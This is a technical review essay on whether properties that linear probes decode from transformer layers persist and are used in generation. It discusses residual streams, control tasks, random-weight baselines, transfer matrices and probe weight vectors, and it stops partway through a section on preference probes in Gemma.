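# Linearly decodable representations across transformer layers: whether they persist and whether generation uses them

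## How layers build up a state and what a linear probe reads from it

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry information about a given property of the input. In a language model, the property may be a word's part of speech, the truth of a sentence or the difficulty of a question. Researchers usually train one probe per layer and plot accuracy against depth. Accuracy often rises over the first layers and then stays high through the last one.

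Such a curve suggests that the model computes the property early and keeps it, and that the property shapes what the model writes. Both are claims about mechanism, but a probe's accuracy only shows that a classifier could decode the property. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, inferred from a similar curve that models preserve the structure instead of repeatedly recomputing it, but they treated its role in generation as a separate question for experiment.

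### Tokens, positions and layers

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a position in the sequence. The model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary from the tokens so far. A sampling rule uses these scores to pick the next token, which is added to the sequence, and the model runs again.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that keeps one vector of numbers at each position and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that depends only on which token it is. Each layer then has two parts. Its attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions, and its MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron, a small network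 inside the large one) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + attention write + MLP write

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, and a write is whatever a sublayer, or a whole layer, adds. The MLP works from a vector that already includes the attention write of its own layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, follow the rule back to the embedding and get the unrolled form:

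h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum of all attention writes and MLP writes in layers 1 to ℓ

(Both formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each sublayer.)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and base their account of the transformer on it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing itself. Every sublayer reads from it through a linear projection and writes to it by addition. Each attention sublayer has several heads working in parallel, and a single head often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. They conclude, "Once added, information persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it."

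That is the best architectural argument for preservation, but it holds only if later layers don't delete the information. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints of deletion. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads seem to subtract what they read at their own position. Crowding may be the reason, since halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the preceding layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. This evidence comes from patterns in the weights, so it suggests that models can delete information but doesn't show how often they delete any given property.

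Although the state is a sum of the layers' writes, the network's behaviour is not additive, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains. Adding a vector v to the state after layer 10 changes the input to layers 11 to 20, and so changes what they write. Because their MLPs and normalisation steps are nonlinear, no simple function of v predicts these changes. The state after layer 20 therefore changes by v plus the changes in the later writes. Removing a write while the model runs also changes the later writes, so the effect is not the same as deleting one term from the sum.

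Some 2026 designs no longer simply add each layer's output to a single running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from DeepSeek, describes several parallel streams at each position. At every layer, a matrix whose rows and columns each sum to one mixes the streams before the layer's output is added. The total over all streams therefore still grows by addition, but what an early layer wrote spreads among the streams. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) departs further from the simple sum. Each sublayer takes as input a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, and the model computes the weights as it runs. Layer 5's output could then be nearly absent from layer 20's input but prominent in layer 30's, so it is no longer clear what it would mean for information to stay in place.

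### From a state to the generated text

A state at some layer and position can change the text in two ways. The first is through later layers at the same position, which read the state and add their outputs to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

The other route is through attention, which carries information to later positions. Each head computes a key and a value from the state at every position, and a query from the state at the current one. How well the query matches an earlier position's key determines how much weight that position receives. The head averages the values using these weights, applies one more linear map, and adds the result to the state at the current position. An earlier state's key therefore affects how much the head draws from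 that position, while its value affects what information the head adds.

The order of the layers limits both routes. Attention in layer 20 computes its keys and values from the output of layer 19, so no later position reads the output of the last layer. In the middle of a prompt, the next-token scores don't matter either, because the next token is already given. The last layer's output at such a position therefore cannot influence the answer, even if a probe decodes a property from it with high accuracy. At the final position of the prompt, the last layer's output determines the scores for the first answer token, and later positions can read the states from earlier layers through attention.

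States also hold more than the next token requires. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) gives two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes a feature at one position because later positions will need it. Under the "breadcrumbs" account, the features that help most with the current token are also the ones that help later. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others where it has no use.

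Rofin and colleagues measured these influences in a small transformer trained on random games of Othello. They looked at board squares with no bearing on the next legal move and estimated how much each part of the training signal had pushed the model towards representing them. The 95% confidence intervals were 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing, 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching, and −4.69 to 2.74 for the direct signal from predicting the next move. Only the last interval includes zero. The mechanism needs only shared weights, which every transformer has, so it could also operate in chatbots, although they differ considerably from this toy model. A probe may well decode a feature at a position where it is a by-product of those shared weights.

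### The probe and the accuracy curve

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying image classifiers. For a property with D possible values, they fit this formula to the vector h at one layer:

predicted probabilities = softmax(W h + b)

The matrix W has one row of weights per value, b is a list of D constants, and softmax turns the D results into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts only W and b, not the model. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers at many points of the network. A yes-or-no property needs only a single weight vector, whose direction in the residual stream is called the probe direction.

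A linear probe's error measures how hard it is for a linear classifier to extract the answer from a layer, not how much information the layer contains. In ResNet-50, a classifier of photographs, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, even though no layer can contain more information about the picture than the pixels do. In a transformer, accuracy at one position can also rise because attention brings in information from other positions. The vector at the end of a prompt initially encodes only the identity of the last token.

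To make their curve, Raimondi and Gabbrielli took 1,128 questions from two educational datasets. Each question came labeled with one of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks cognitive demand from *Remember* to *Create*, with 188 questions per level. They ran the questions through four open models of 32 to 36 layers and saved the final token's vector after every layer. For each layer, they trained a new probe on five sixths of the questions and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with a different sixth held out each time until every question had been tested once.

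The onset layer is the first layer at which probe accuracy passes a chosen high threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it was layer 2 in the Qwen model, layer 4 in Llama and in a DeepSeek model derived from Llama, and layer 11 in Gemma. Accuracy then stayed about level over a run of layers, called a plateau. Each layer has its own probe, so a plateau shows that some linear classifier succeeds at each of these layers, but the classifiers may differ.

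Testing on unseen questions was essential because accuracy on the training questions would be uninformative. Each training set had 940 questions, and the vectors have 2,560 or 4,096 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always fit any labels, even random ones.

### Chance level and control tasks

Accuracy on unseen questions has to be compared with a baseline. With six equally frequent levels, the chance level is 16.7%, which is easy to beat. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's probes were already well above it in the first layers, which they attribute to surface cues in the wording. Alain and Bengio found a starker case with handwritten digits. In an untrained network with random weights, probe error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers.

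In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring a probe's selectivity, which is the gap between its accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to encode these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with a hidden layer could have got most of its score by memorising words.

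Controls can reverse the ranking of two layers, so comparing layers by accuracy alone can be misleading. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but much lower selectivity (26.0 points to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suspect that word identity was easier to read off the first layer.

The right control for a probe depends on which shortcut the probe might be using. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) on labels shuffled across whole sequences. These controls averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning works when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning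 succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the state's position. One control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat this control on AUROC (a measure of ranking where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

A property is decodable at a layer, then, when a linear probe predicts it on held-out data better than suitable controls do.

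### Changing the state

A property can be decodable from a state without affecting the model's output. Barez and colleagues note that a state may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. To find out what a state contributes, researchers have to change it and observe the output, which they do in three main ways.

- In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component, a write or a direction during a run of the model, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. A change in the output is evidence that the output depended on that part; the absence of a change is weaker evidence, because other components may make up for the loss.
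- In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run with the matching activation from a run on a different input. They then observe how far the output moves towards the one that belongs to the other input.
- In steering, they add a chosen vector, such as a probe direction, to the activations while the model generates text. If the text changes as expected, the vector can influence the output, which is less than showing that the model normally relies on it.

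These terms separate the two claims about the flat curve into two questions. The first is whether the representation is preserved, meaning that a probe succeeds at a late layer because of what the model had written by the onset layer and then left in place. The second is whether the representation is used, meaning that the output in normal operation depends on the property's value at that layer and position. A property can remain unchanged in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 32 without affecting the answer, while one that later layers recompute can determine it.

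## From a flat accuracy curve to a preserved representation

Raimondi and Gabbrielli found that their probes for Bloom levels stayed about equally accurate after the onset layer. They concluded directly from this plateau that the structure is "preserved in the residual stream rather than being repeatedly recomputed", and that deeper layers hold an estimate the model has already made.

Written out, the argument has three premises:

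1. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream and overwrites nothing.
2. No later layer cancels what the early layers wrote about the Bloom level.
3. Probes decode the level about equally well at every layer from the onset layer on.

Even if all of this is true, it does not follow that the late probes succeed because of the early writes. Let ℓ* be the onset layer, u(k) the total write of layer k, and w the weight vector that the probe at some later layer ℓ uses for one Bloom level. Leaving out the probe's constant, its score for that level is

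w · h(ℓ) = w · h(ℓ*) + w · u(ℓ*+1) + … + w · u(ℓ)

High accuracy means that the total on the left sorts the questions correctly. Preservation requires that the first term on the right does this sorting. A single late write could instead supply the whole signal and give the same accuracy.

The premise that later layers don't cancel early writes also has weak support. Raimondi and Gabbrielli did not measure cancellation, and Elhage and colleagues saw signs that some neurons and attention heads delete information. The plateau partly supports the premise, because accuracy would have dropped if later layers had cancelled the early writes without replacing them. But cancellation followed by replacement would not show in the curve.

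### Streams that mix

The formula above holds for the four models in the Bloom study, which all have a single ordinary residual stream. It needs changing for models with hyper-connections, the design behind the parallel streams of DeepSeek-V4. There the state at a position is a matrix X with one row per stream, and the update is

X(ℓ+1) = H_res X(ℓ) + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X(ℓ))

H_pre combines the streams into one input for the layer function F, H_post distributes F's output among the streams, and H_res mixes the streams' existing contents. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream, so they don't apply directly to models with several.

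H_res determines how much of the additive premise holds. In the original version, training can set H_res freely, which removes the explicit guarantee of an identity path, as *go-mHC* (2026) notes. Old content may then shrink or grow at every layer. The manifold-constrained version requires H_res to have nonnegative entries, with every row and column summing to one. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent large model, describes a variant that keeps this constraint on the mixing but changes the scale of the new writes, because values above one had compounded over the layers into very large activations.

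Suppose a layer puts a write of size 1 into stream A of a two-stream model, and each later layer keeps three quarters of each stream and swaps the remaining quarter. The write is split 0.75 to 0.25 after one layer and 0.625 to 0.375 after two, and it approaches an even split. The sum over both streams stays at 1, so a probe on the sum would detect the write at full strength, while a probe on stream A would detect it fading towards a half. The streams are also not always interchangeable. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains them on different objectives. In such models, anyone claiming that something stayed in place has to specify whether they mean the total or a single stream.

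### Three networks with the same curve

Even in an ordinary residual stream, training a new probe at every layer does not fully determine what happens to a representation between layers. Three tiny networks with two-dimensional residual streams illustrate this. In each, the vector at the final position starts at (0, 0). An earlier token carries a label y of +1 or −1, which attention can fetch in any layer. In all three networks, layer 1 fetches the label and writes (y, 0), and layer 3 writes nothing, so the networks differ only in layer 2.

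- In the preserving network, layer 2 writes nothing.
- In the re-encoding network, layer 2 reads the first coordinate, a, and writes (−a, a). This moves the label to the second coordinate.
- In the recomputing network, layer 2 has two attention heads. One attends to the final position itself and writes (−a, 0), which erases the old value. The other attends to the earlier token and writes (y, 0).

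| Network | State after layer 1 | State after layers 2 and 3 | Probe accuracy before layer 1, then after layers 1, 2 and 3 | Accuracy after layer 3 if layer 1's write is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving | (y, 0) | (y, 0) | 50%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 50% |
| Re-encoding | (y, 0) | (0, y) | 50%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 50% |
| Recomputing | (y, 0) | (y, 0) | 50%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% |

The accuracy curves are identical. Applying the layer 1 probe at layer 3 would reveal the re-encoding network, because the coordinate that probe reads is now zero. The recomputing network's states match those of the preserving network for every input, so no analysis of recorded states can tell the two apart. Even the total write of layer 2 is zero in both, since the two heads cancel. The difference appears only when someone removes the early write while the network runs.

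Real networks have thousands of dimensions, which gives each probe far more freedom. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, showed that a successful linear probe is weak evidence about geometry. They passed points with two coordinates through a fixed random map to 256 features, then fed these to a small network with 1,024 hidden units. They trained one version of the network to recover the coordinates, with a strong penalty on large weights, and left the weights of another random. A linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from both. But linear functions of the coordinates accounted for 99% of the variance in the trained network's features and only about 20% in the random network's. The paper mainly studies vision models, and its theorem concerns the limit of very many features, so its results don't provide a figure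 for language models. The simulation does show that probes can be equally accurate on a state dominated by a property and on one where the property is a minor component of a curved, complicated representation.

### What accuracy misses near its ceiling

Accuracy can also stay almost flat despite large changes in class separation once a probe gets nearly everything right. Suppose two equally common classes have scores along the probe direction that are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart. The best cut-off then classifies a fraction Φ(d/(2σ)) correctly, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Doubling d from 4σ to 8σ raises accuracy only from 97.7% to 99.997%.

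For the Bloom levels, the highest accuracy a probe can reach may be well below 100%. The probes mostly confuse neighbouring levels, such as *Analyze* and *Evaluate*, and Raimondi and Gabbrielli note that human raters also find these boundaries hard to judge. If some of the labels are more or less arbitrary, the curve would flatten near 90% even if the states kept changing.

The states keep changing in the deeper layers. Raimondi and Gabbrielli averaged the states of the questions at each level and measured the distance between the averages of neighbouring levels. In Llama, the distances start small, rise sharply from about layer 5 and keep growing through the deeper layers. The other models behave similarly. They write that deeper layers "actively amplify geometric distinctions", which fits poorly with the idea that those layers just keep an existing estimate.

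The additive rule allows a stronger conclusion than they draw. The difference between two levels' averages after a layer equals the difference before it plus the difference between the levels' average writes. If the distance has grown, the writes must differ by level, so the later layers do write something that depends on the Bloom level. The distances alone don't show whether this is a stronger copy of the early signal, a fresh derivation of the level, or preparation for the answer, which could also vary by level because a *Create* question calls for a different opening from a *Remember* question.

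Growing distances also don't show that the levels become easier to tell apart. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the typical size of activations in OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model, grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. If d and σ both grow eightfold, Φ(d/2σ) doesn't change. The study also added random noise to activations until the probes failed. During training, late layers came to tolerate roughly 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones. With every layer at the same scale, the ratio fell to about 2, and Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that even this remaining difference is real robustness. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's distances are in raw units, so scale could account for much of their growth.

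The comparison is cleaner within a single layer. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of the same model on moral stories, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on Darwin's prose. Probes distinguished morally loaded sentences from neutral ones with 74%, 75% and 75% accuracy, respectively. After a correction for scale, the copy trained on repeated statements tolerated noise of 1.37 before its probes failed, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95% interval for its difference from the story-trained copy is 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero. This is modest evidence that probes with the same accuracy can have different margins.

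### What the words alone give away

A Bloom label is a judgement about the text of a question, so any state that retains the text retains the label in some form. Often a single verb suggests the label: *define* and *list* go with *Remember*, *justify* with *Evaluate*, and *design* with *Create*. Raimondi and Gabbrielli tested how well such clues predict the label by training classifiers on the text alone. A classifier using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, reached 73% accuracy, and one using sentence embeddings reached 62%. The layer probes reached 90%.

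Word counts recover about three quarters of the probes' gain over the 16.7% chance level. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to predict the length of a model's response from its state at the end of the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the average error was 58.7 tokens when always guessing the median, 50.5 for a regression on prompt length and word counts, and 42.3 for the probe. The regression on these surface features therefore achieved half of the probe's improvement over the median guess.

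The probes' 17-point advantage over word counts shows that the states support finer distinctions than isolated words do, but not that those distinctions concern cognitive demand. Phrasing is a likely alternative explanation. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect that phrasing is why the probes repeatedly confuse *Apply* and *Create*, which are not neighbours in the taxonomy but are both often phrased as commands.

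The test is harder if the probe can't rely on individual words. Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of sentences whose moral sense depends on the combination of words, such as lying to *protect* a brother and lying to *humiliate* him. A probe trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth, with almost no shared contrast words, reached 84.8% accuracy, while a classifier based on word counts fell to 59.8%. A similar test for Bloom levels could train the probe on questions with some verbs and test it on questions with others.

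### Untrained networks

A text baseline shows how well a simple classifier can do from the words alone. An untrained network shows what information the architecture passes along without training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with untrained networks into a statistical test by training probes on the real model and on 100 copies with random weights. The p-value is (1 + the number of random copies whose probe does at least as well as the real model's) / 101.

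Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than random guessing. No layer beat the random networks by a statistically significant margin, although the gap widened in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks by a significant margin. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings, and random layers preserve it.

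Geography is the most instructive case for a plateau. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. From the embeddings alone, they explained about 45% of the variance (R² ≈ 0.45). When all the layers were given random weights but the trained embeddings were kept, the probes still explained about 38% at the last layer. Layers that compute nothing about geography thus produce a gently sloping curve. The trained layers end up clearly above it, and only that difference can be credited to them.

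Features can also be read from newer models with random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested random-weight versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B, which scored 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.5 for chance. The paper's proposed explanation is that similarities between input embeddings survive random projections. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls information emergent from pre-training only if the trained model scores higher than a random network of the same architecture.

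Raimondi and Gabbrielli report no such control. In an untrained transformer, attention typically spreads almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so the vector at the end of a question receives roughly an average of their embeddings. Since word counts alone give 73% accuracy, probes on that vector would probably beat chance at every layer, perhaps with a flat curve, though they might fall far short of 90%. Their accuracy would reflect preserved information about the words, since the untrained network would not be estimating cognitive level.

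### Information is not the same as access

Information theory helps to separate two things that accuracy curves run together. Let H(ℓ) stand for the vectors at all positions after layer ℓ, and Y for the property. The next layer computes H(ℓ+1) from H(ℓ) and nothing else. By the data processing inequality, the mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity tells about another, cannot grow:

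I(Y; H(ℓ+1)) ≤ I(Y; H(ℓ))

This limit applies to all positions together; a single position can still gain information through attention. In the toy networks, the positions jointly hold one bit about y from the start, while the final position holds none before layer 1 and one bit after it. The Bloom probes read only the final position, so their accuracy may rise early both because information reaches that position and because the information changes form.

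Information need not shrink either. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position of a standard transformer. The distance between two prompts' vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, and one example with a nonzero distance rules out the first case. Random initialisation therefore avoids this set with probability one, and gradient descent can't move the weights into it. Deliberate choices can still make two prompts' vectors identical, for instance giving two words the same embedding or rounding numbers coarsely. Nikolaou and colleagues found no identical vectors in billions of comparisons on six models. Across the layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 3 models,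 the distances between even the closest last-token vectors were far above their threshold of 10⁻⁶.

If the vector identifies the question at every layer, it also determines whatever follows from the question, including the Bloom level. Information about the Bloom level is then the same at layer 5 and layer 30, as is information about properties that no linear probe can decode. The claim that information is preserved is therefore true of almost anything in the prompt. It is much weaker than the claim that the model computes an estimate in an early layer and leaves it unchanged in later ones.

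### Properties that fade

A plateau is informative because not every property stays linearly decodable once it has become so. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, covering six languages between them, for two properties of a word: its inflection (plural, past tense and so on) and its lexeme, the dictionary word behind it, such as *walk* for *walked*. In English, linear probes for inflection stayed at about 90% to 100% accuracy through all layers, while probes for the lexeme started at 80% to 100% and got worse with depth. The steepest decline in lexeme accuracy was in Turkish, from 95% to 25%.

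Predicting lexemes is harder than predicting inflections because there are far more lexemes, and rare words cause many of the errors. Li and Subramani allow that this may explain part of the gap. They also ran Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns random labels to word forms. Inflection probes scored 40 to 60 points higher on the real labels than on the random ones, while lexeme probes scored barely higher. Li and Subramani take the small lexeme margin as a sign of surface correlations, but it is hard to interpret. If a state identifies the word form, a probe can learn random labels from it too, so the margin would be small even if the model encoded the lexeme perfectly well.

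A property can become harder to decode without any layer deleting it. Suppose the early layers separate two classes by d = 4 along some direction, with a spread of σ = 1, which gives 97.7% accuracy. If later layers write unrelated information that raises the spread to 4, accuracy along that direction falls to 69%, even though the early write is still in the sum.

A plateau therefore shows that a trained model's later writes to the residual stream either leave the property decodable or replace it with something equivalent. It also means that the attention heads and MLPs at each of those layers could read the property from the stream.

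Li and Subramani also probed attention outputs separately, which gives some evidence of where the late accuracy comes from. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy was only about 20% to 40% on attention outputs but 60% to 90% on the residual stream. The lexeme evidently stays readable there because of the stream's earlier content or the MLPs, not attention. Inflection, the property with the flat curve, had 70% to 100% accuracy on attention outputs. Attention therefore keeps writing inflection into the stream, perhaps by copying what it reads there, and a late probe could be relying on the original signal or on any that attention added later.

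Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, reports a plateau in decodability alongside computation that depends on the decoded information. Small transformers learned to complete sentences from an artificial grammar in which hidden symbols generate the visible tokens. The most abstract symbol that Parley probed covers the first nine tokens. In networks of 6 and 12 layers, it became decodable at the ninth token around the middle layer and remained so to the end. At the final position, probes for the missing last token kept improving through the second half of the network, and the best possible prediction of that token requires the symbol. This is close to Raimondi and Gabbrielli's picture of an early estimate that later layers build on. But Parley, too, trained a new probe at every layer, so the plateau is consistent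 both with a representation that stays unchanged after the middle layer and with one that later layers keep rewriting.

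## When two layers hold the same representation

A plateau does not show whether its layers hold the same representation. Two states can be the same in four ways: they may carry the same information about a property, encode it along the same direction, give it the same size relative to the rest of the stream, or have the same effect on later components when the property's value changes. A write that stays in place keeps its direction, but other writes can change its relative size, and its effect depends on which components have yet to read it.

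A small example shows how the four differ. At one position, the state after layer 5 is (2y, 0, r), where y is a label and r is unrelated content, each either +1 or −1, with r chosen at random. By layer 10, further writes have made the unrelated content eight times larger. In layer 12, an attention head copies the first coordinate to a later position, and the label can affect the answer only through this copy. Between layers 14 and 20, the model moves the label to the second coordinate.

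| After layer | State | Accuracy of a new probe | Accuracy of the layer 5 probe | Size of the label once the vector has length 1 | Does flipping y here change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (2y, 0, r) | 100% | 100% | 0.89 | Yes |
| 10 | (2y, 0, 8r) | 100% | 100% | 0.24 | Yes |
| 14 | (2y, 0, 8r) | 100% | 100% | 0.24 | No |
| 20 | (0, 2y, 8r) | 100% | 50% | 0.24 | No |

The states after layers 5, 10, 14 and 20 all carry the same information. The first two differ only in the label's size relative to the rest of the vector. Normalisation rescales the whole vector before each sublayer, so the label reaches layer 11 at just over a quarter of the strength it had in layer 6. The states after layers 10 and 14 are identical, but the head has already read the label by layer 14, so flipping it there can't change what the head read. After layer 20, the label's direction is different too.

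### The transfer matrix

The column for the layer 5 probe tests whether the direction has stayed the same. Repeating the test for every pair of layers gives the transfer matrix, whose entry T(i, j) is the accuracy of the layer i probe on layer j states, without retraining. The diagonal (i = j) is the ordinary accuracy curve. The off-diagonal entries are meaningful because the residual stream keeps the same coordinates from layer to layer.

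The method comes from neuroscience, where King and Dehaene (2014) called it temporal generalization in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*. Researchers train a classifier on brain activity at one moment and test it at all the others. King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014) used it to compare the brain's responses to two kinds of unexpected sound. A local novelty set off a series of distinct, short-lived patterns, while an unexpected sequence of five sounds produced one pattern that lasted several hundred milliseconds. *Ensemble representations reveal distinct neural coding of visual working memory* explains that a stable code appears in the matrix of results as a rectangular block and a changing code as a diagonal.

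The matrix can be interpreted the same way for layers. In a square block, a probe from any layer works at every other layer in the block, so the property can be decoded in the same way throughout. In a narrow diagonal, each probe works only at its own layer and perhaps a few neighbours, so the code changes across layers even if the accuracy curve is flat. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* quantifies the difference by comparing the matrix's rows with its diagonal. For a property decodable at 28 layers, the code is stable if the average probe works at 25 of them, but not if it works at only 3.

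Results need more careful interpretation when a probe transfers between layers in only one direction. Suppose an early state is (y, r), and a later layer adds (0, 4y), which gives (y, r + 4y). The early probe with the widest margin uses only the first coordinate, so it still classifies every later state correctly. The widest-margin probe at the later layer has weights (1, 3), because the second coordinate now carries a stronger copy of the label. On early states it computes y + 3r, which has the same sign as r, so its accuracy is 50%. The late probe fails on early states even though the first coordinate holds y at both layers. The opposite asymmetry, in which only the late probe transfers, could arise if later layers removed the stronger of two early copies.

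Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an 8-layer transformer on written-out solutions to Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of new grids. They used 243 probes to predict whether a given digit was already in a given row, column or box, and counted a prediction as correct only if it was right for all 27 rows, columns and boxes. Probes from layers 4 to 7 transferred almost perfectly among those layers, while probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer.

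Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the model has not yet formed the representation in these early layers, so probes trained there had little to learn. Those early failures therefore don't point to a different code. Poor transfer in a row suggests a change of code only if the probe works on the layer it was trained on, which the row's diagonal entry shows.

Accuracy can also fall because a probe's cut-off stops fitting while its direction still does. Kniazev and Fijalkow took probes trained at the end of the puzzle's clues and applied them to later positions in the solution. Accuracy fell towards zero as the grid filled up, because the cut-offs suited a much emptier grid. In the middle layers, the AUROC stayed at 1.0, so the probes there still ranked every case correctly. Growth in the size of activations between layers could have the same effect, so a transfer matrix should include a ranking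 measure alongside accuracy.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli reported only the diagonal for the Bloom levels. They could compute the full matrix from the states they saved, using the same held-out questions.

### Probe weights and class means

A quicker method is to compute the cosine between the two probes' weight vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. But a probe's weights depend on the noise it has to cancel as well as on the direction that represents the property.

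Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel carries the signal. The noise in the two channels is correlated, with variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). It puts twice as much weight on the second channel, which has no signal, because that channel helps cancel the noise in the first.

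Suppose the channels are two coordinates of the residual stream, and a later layer changes only the sign of the noise covariance, to +0.30. The class averages stay the same, but the best weights become (1, −2), and their cosine with the earlier weights is −0.6. By that measure, the representation has nearly reversed. The early probe is 99% accurate at its own layer and 81% accurate at the later one. A classifier that uses the difference between the class averages, (3, 0), is 93% accurate at both.

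Class means also show more directly what later components receive. If a head reads the stream through a vector v, the head's average input differs between the classes by v · (μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. When μ₊ − μ₋ is the same at two layers, every linear reader gets the same average signal from both (before normalisation). Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert a probe's weights into such a pattern. For a single probe, the pattern is proportional to the data's covariance matrix times the weights, which turns (1, 2) back into a multiple of (1, 0).

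There is some evidence that class means transfer better in practice. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes from one language model to another and found that mean-shift probes transferred best across its core tasks. This result applies to layers only by analogy, because transfer between models is a harder problem. Class means also have a weakness, since they include everything that differs on average between the classes, such as sentence length. Reporting them alongside the weights and the transfer matrix would show readers which of the three disagree.

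Weight cosines can still be informative when independent evidence supports them. In the Sudoku model, Kniazev and Fijalkow compared probes that predict whether a digit could go in a given cell. At layer 6, the cosine averaged about 0.65 for two cells that share both a box and a row or column, 0.33 for cells that share only one of these, and close to zero for the rest. This pattern led them to try row, column and box probes, which confirmed it.

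### A preference direction in Gemma

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, report weight cosines, a transfer matrix and the effects of steering for the same property. They gave the open model Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and had it choose which to complete. They used these choices to calculate a utility score for each task. A linear probe predicted the scores from the state at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. Its predictions correlated with the actual scores at r = 0.87 for unseen tasks and r = 0.83 for tasks on topics absent from its training data.

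They trained such probes at 20 layers. The correlation was already about 0.6 at layer 2, rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, and declined slowly up to layer 59. The probes' weight vectors fell into two families, layers 2 to 17 and layers 29 to 59, though nothing in the correlation curve suggests this change of code. Within the late family, any two probes had a cosine of at least 0.5, and adjacent ones at least 0.8. Early probes were almost at right angles to late ones. The transfer matrix showed a similar pattern. A probe trained at any layer from 26 on predicted the scores well at any other layer in that range, but transfer between the early and late halves was poor.

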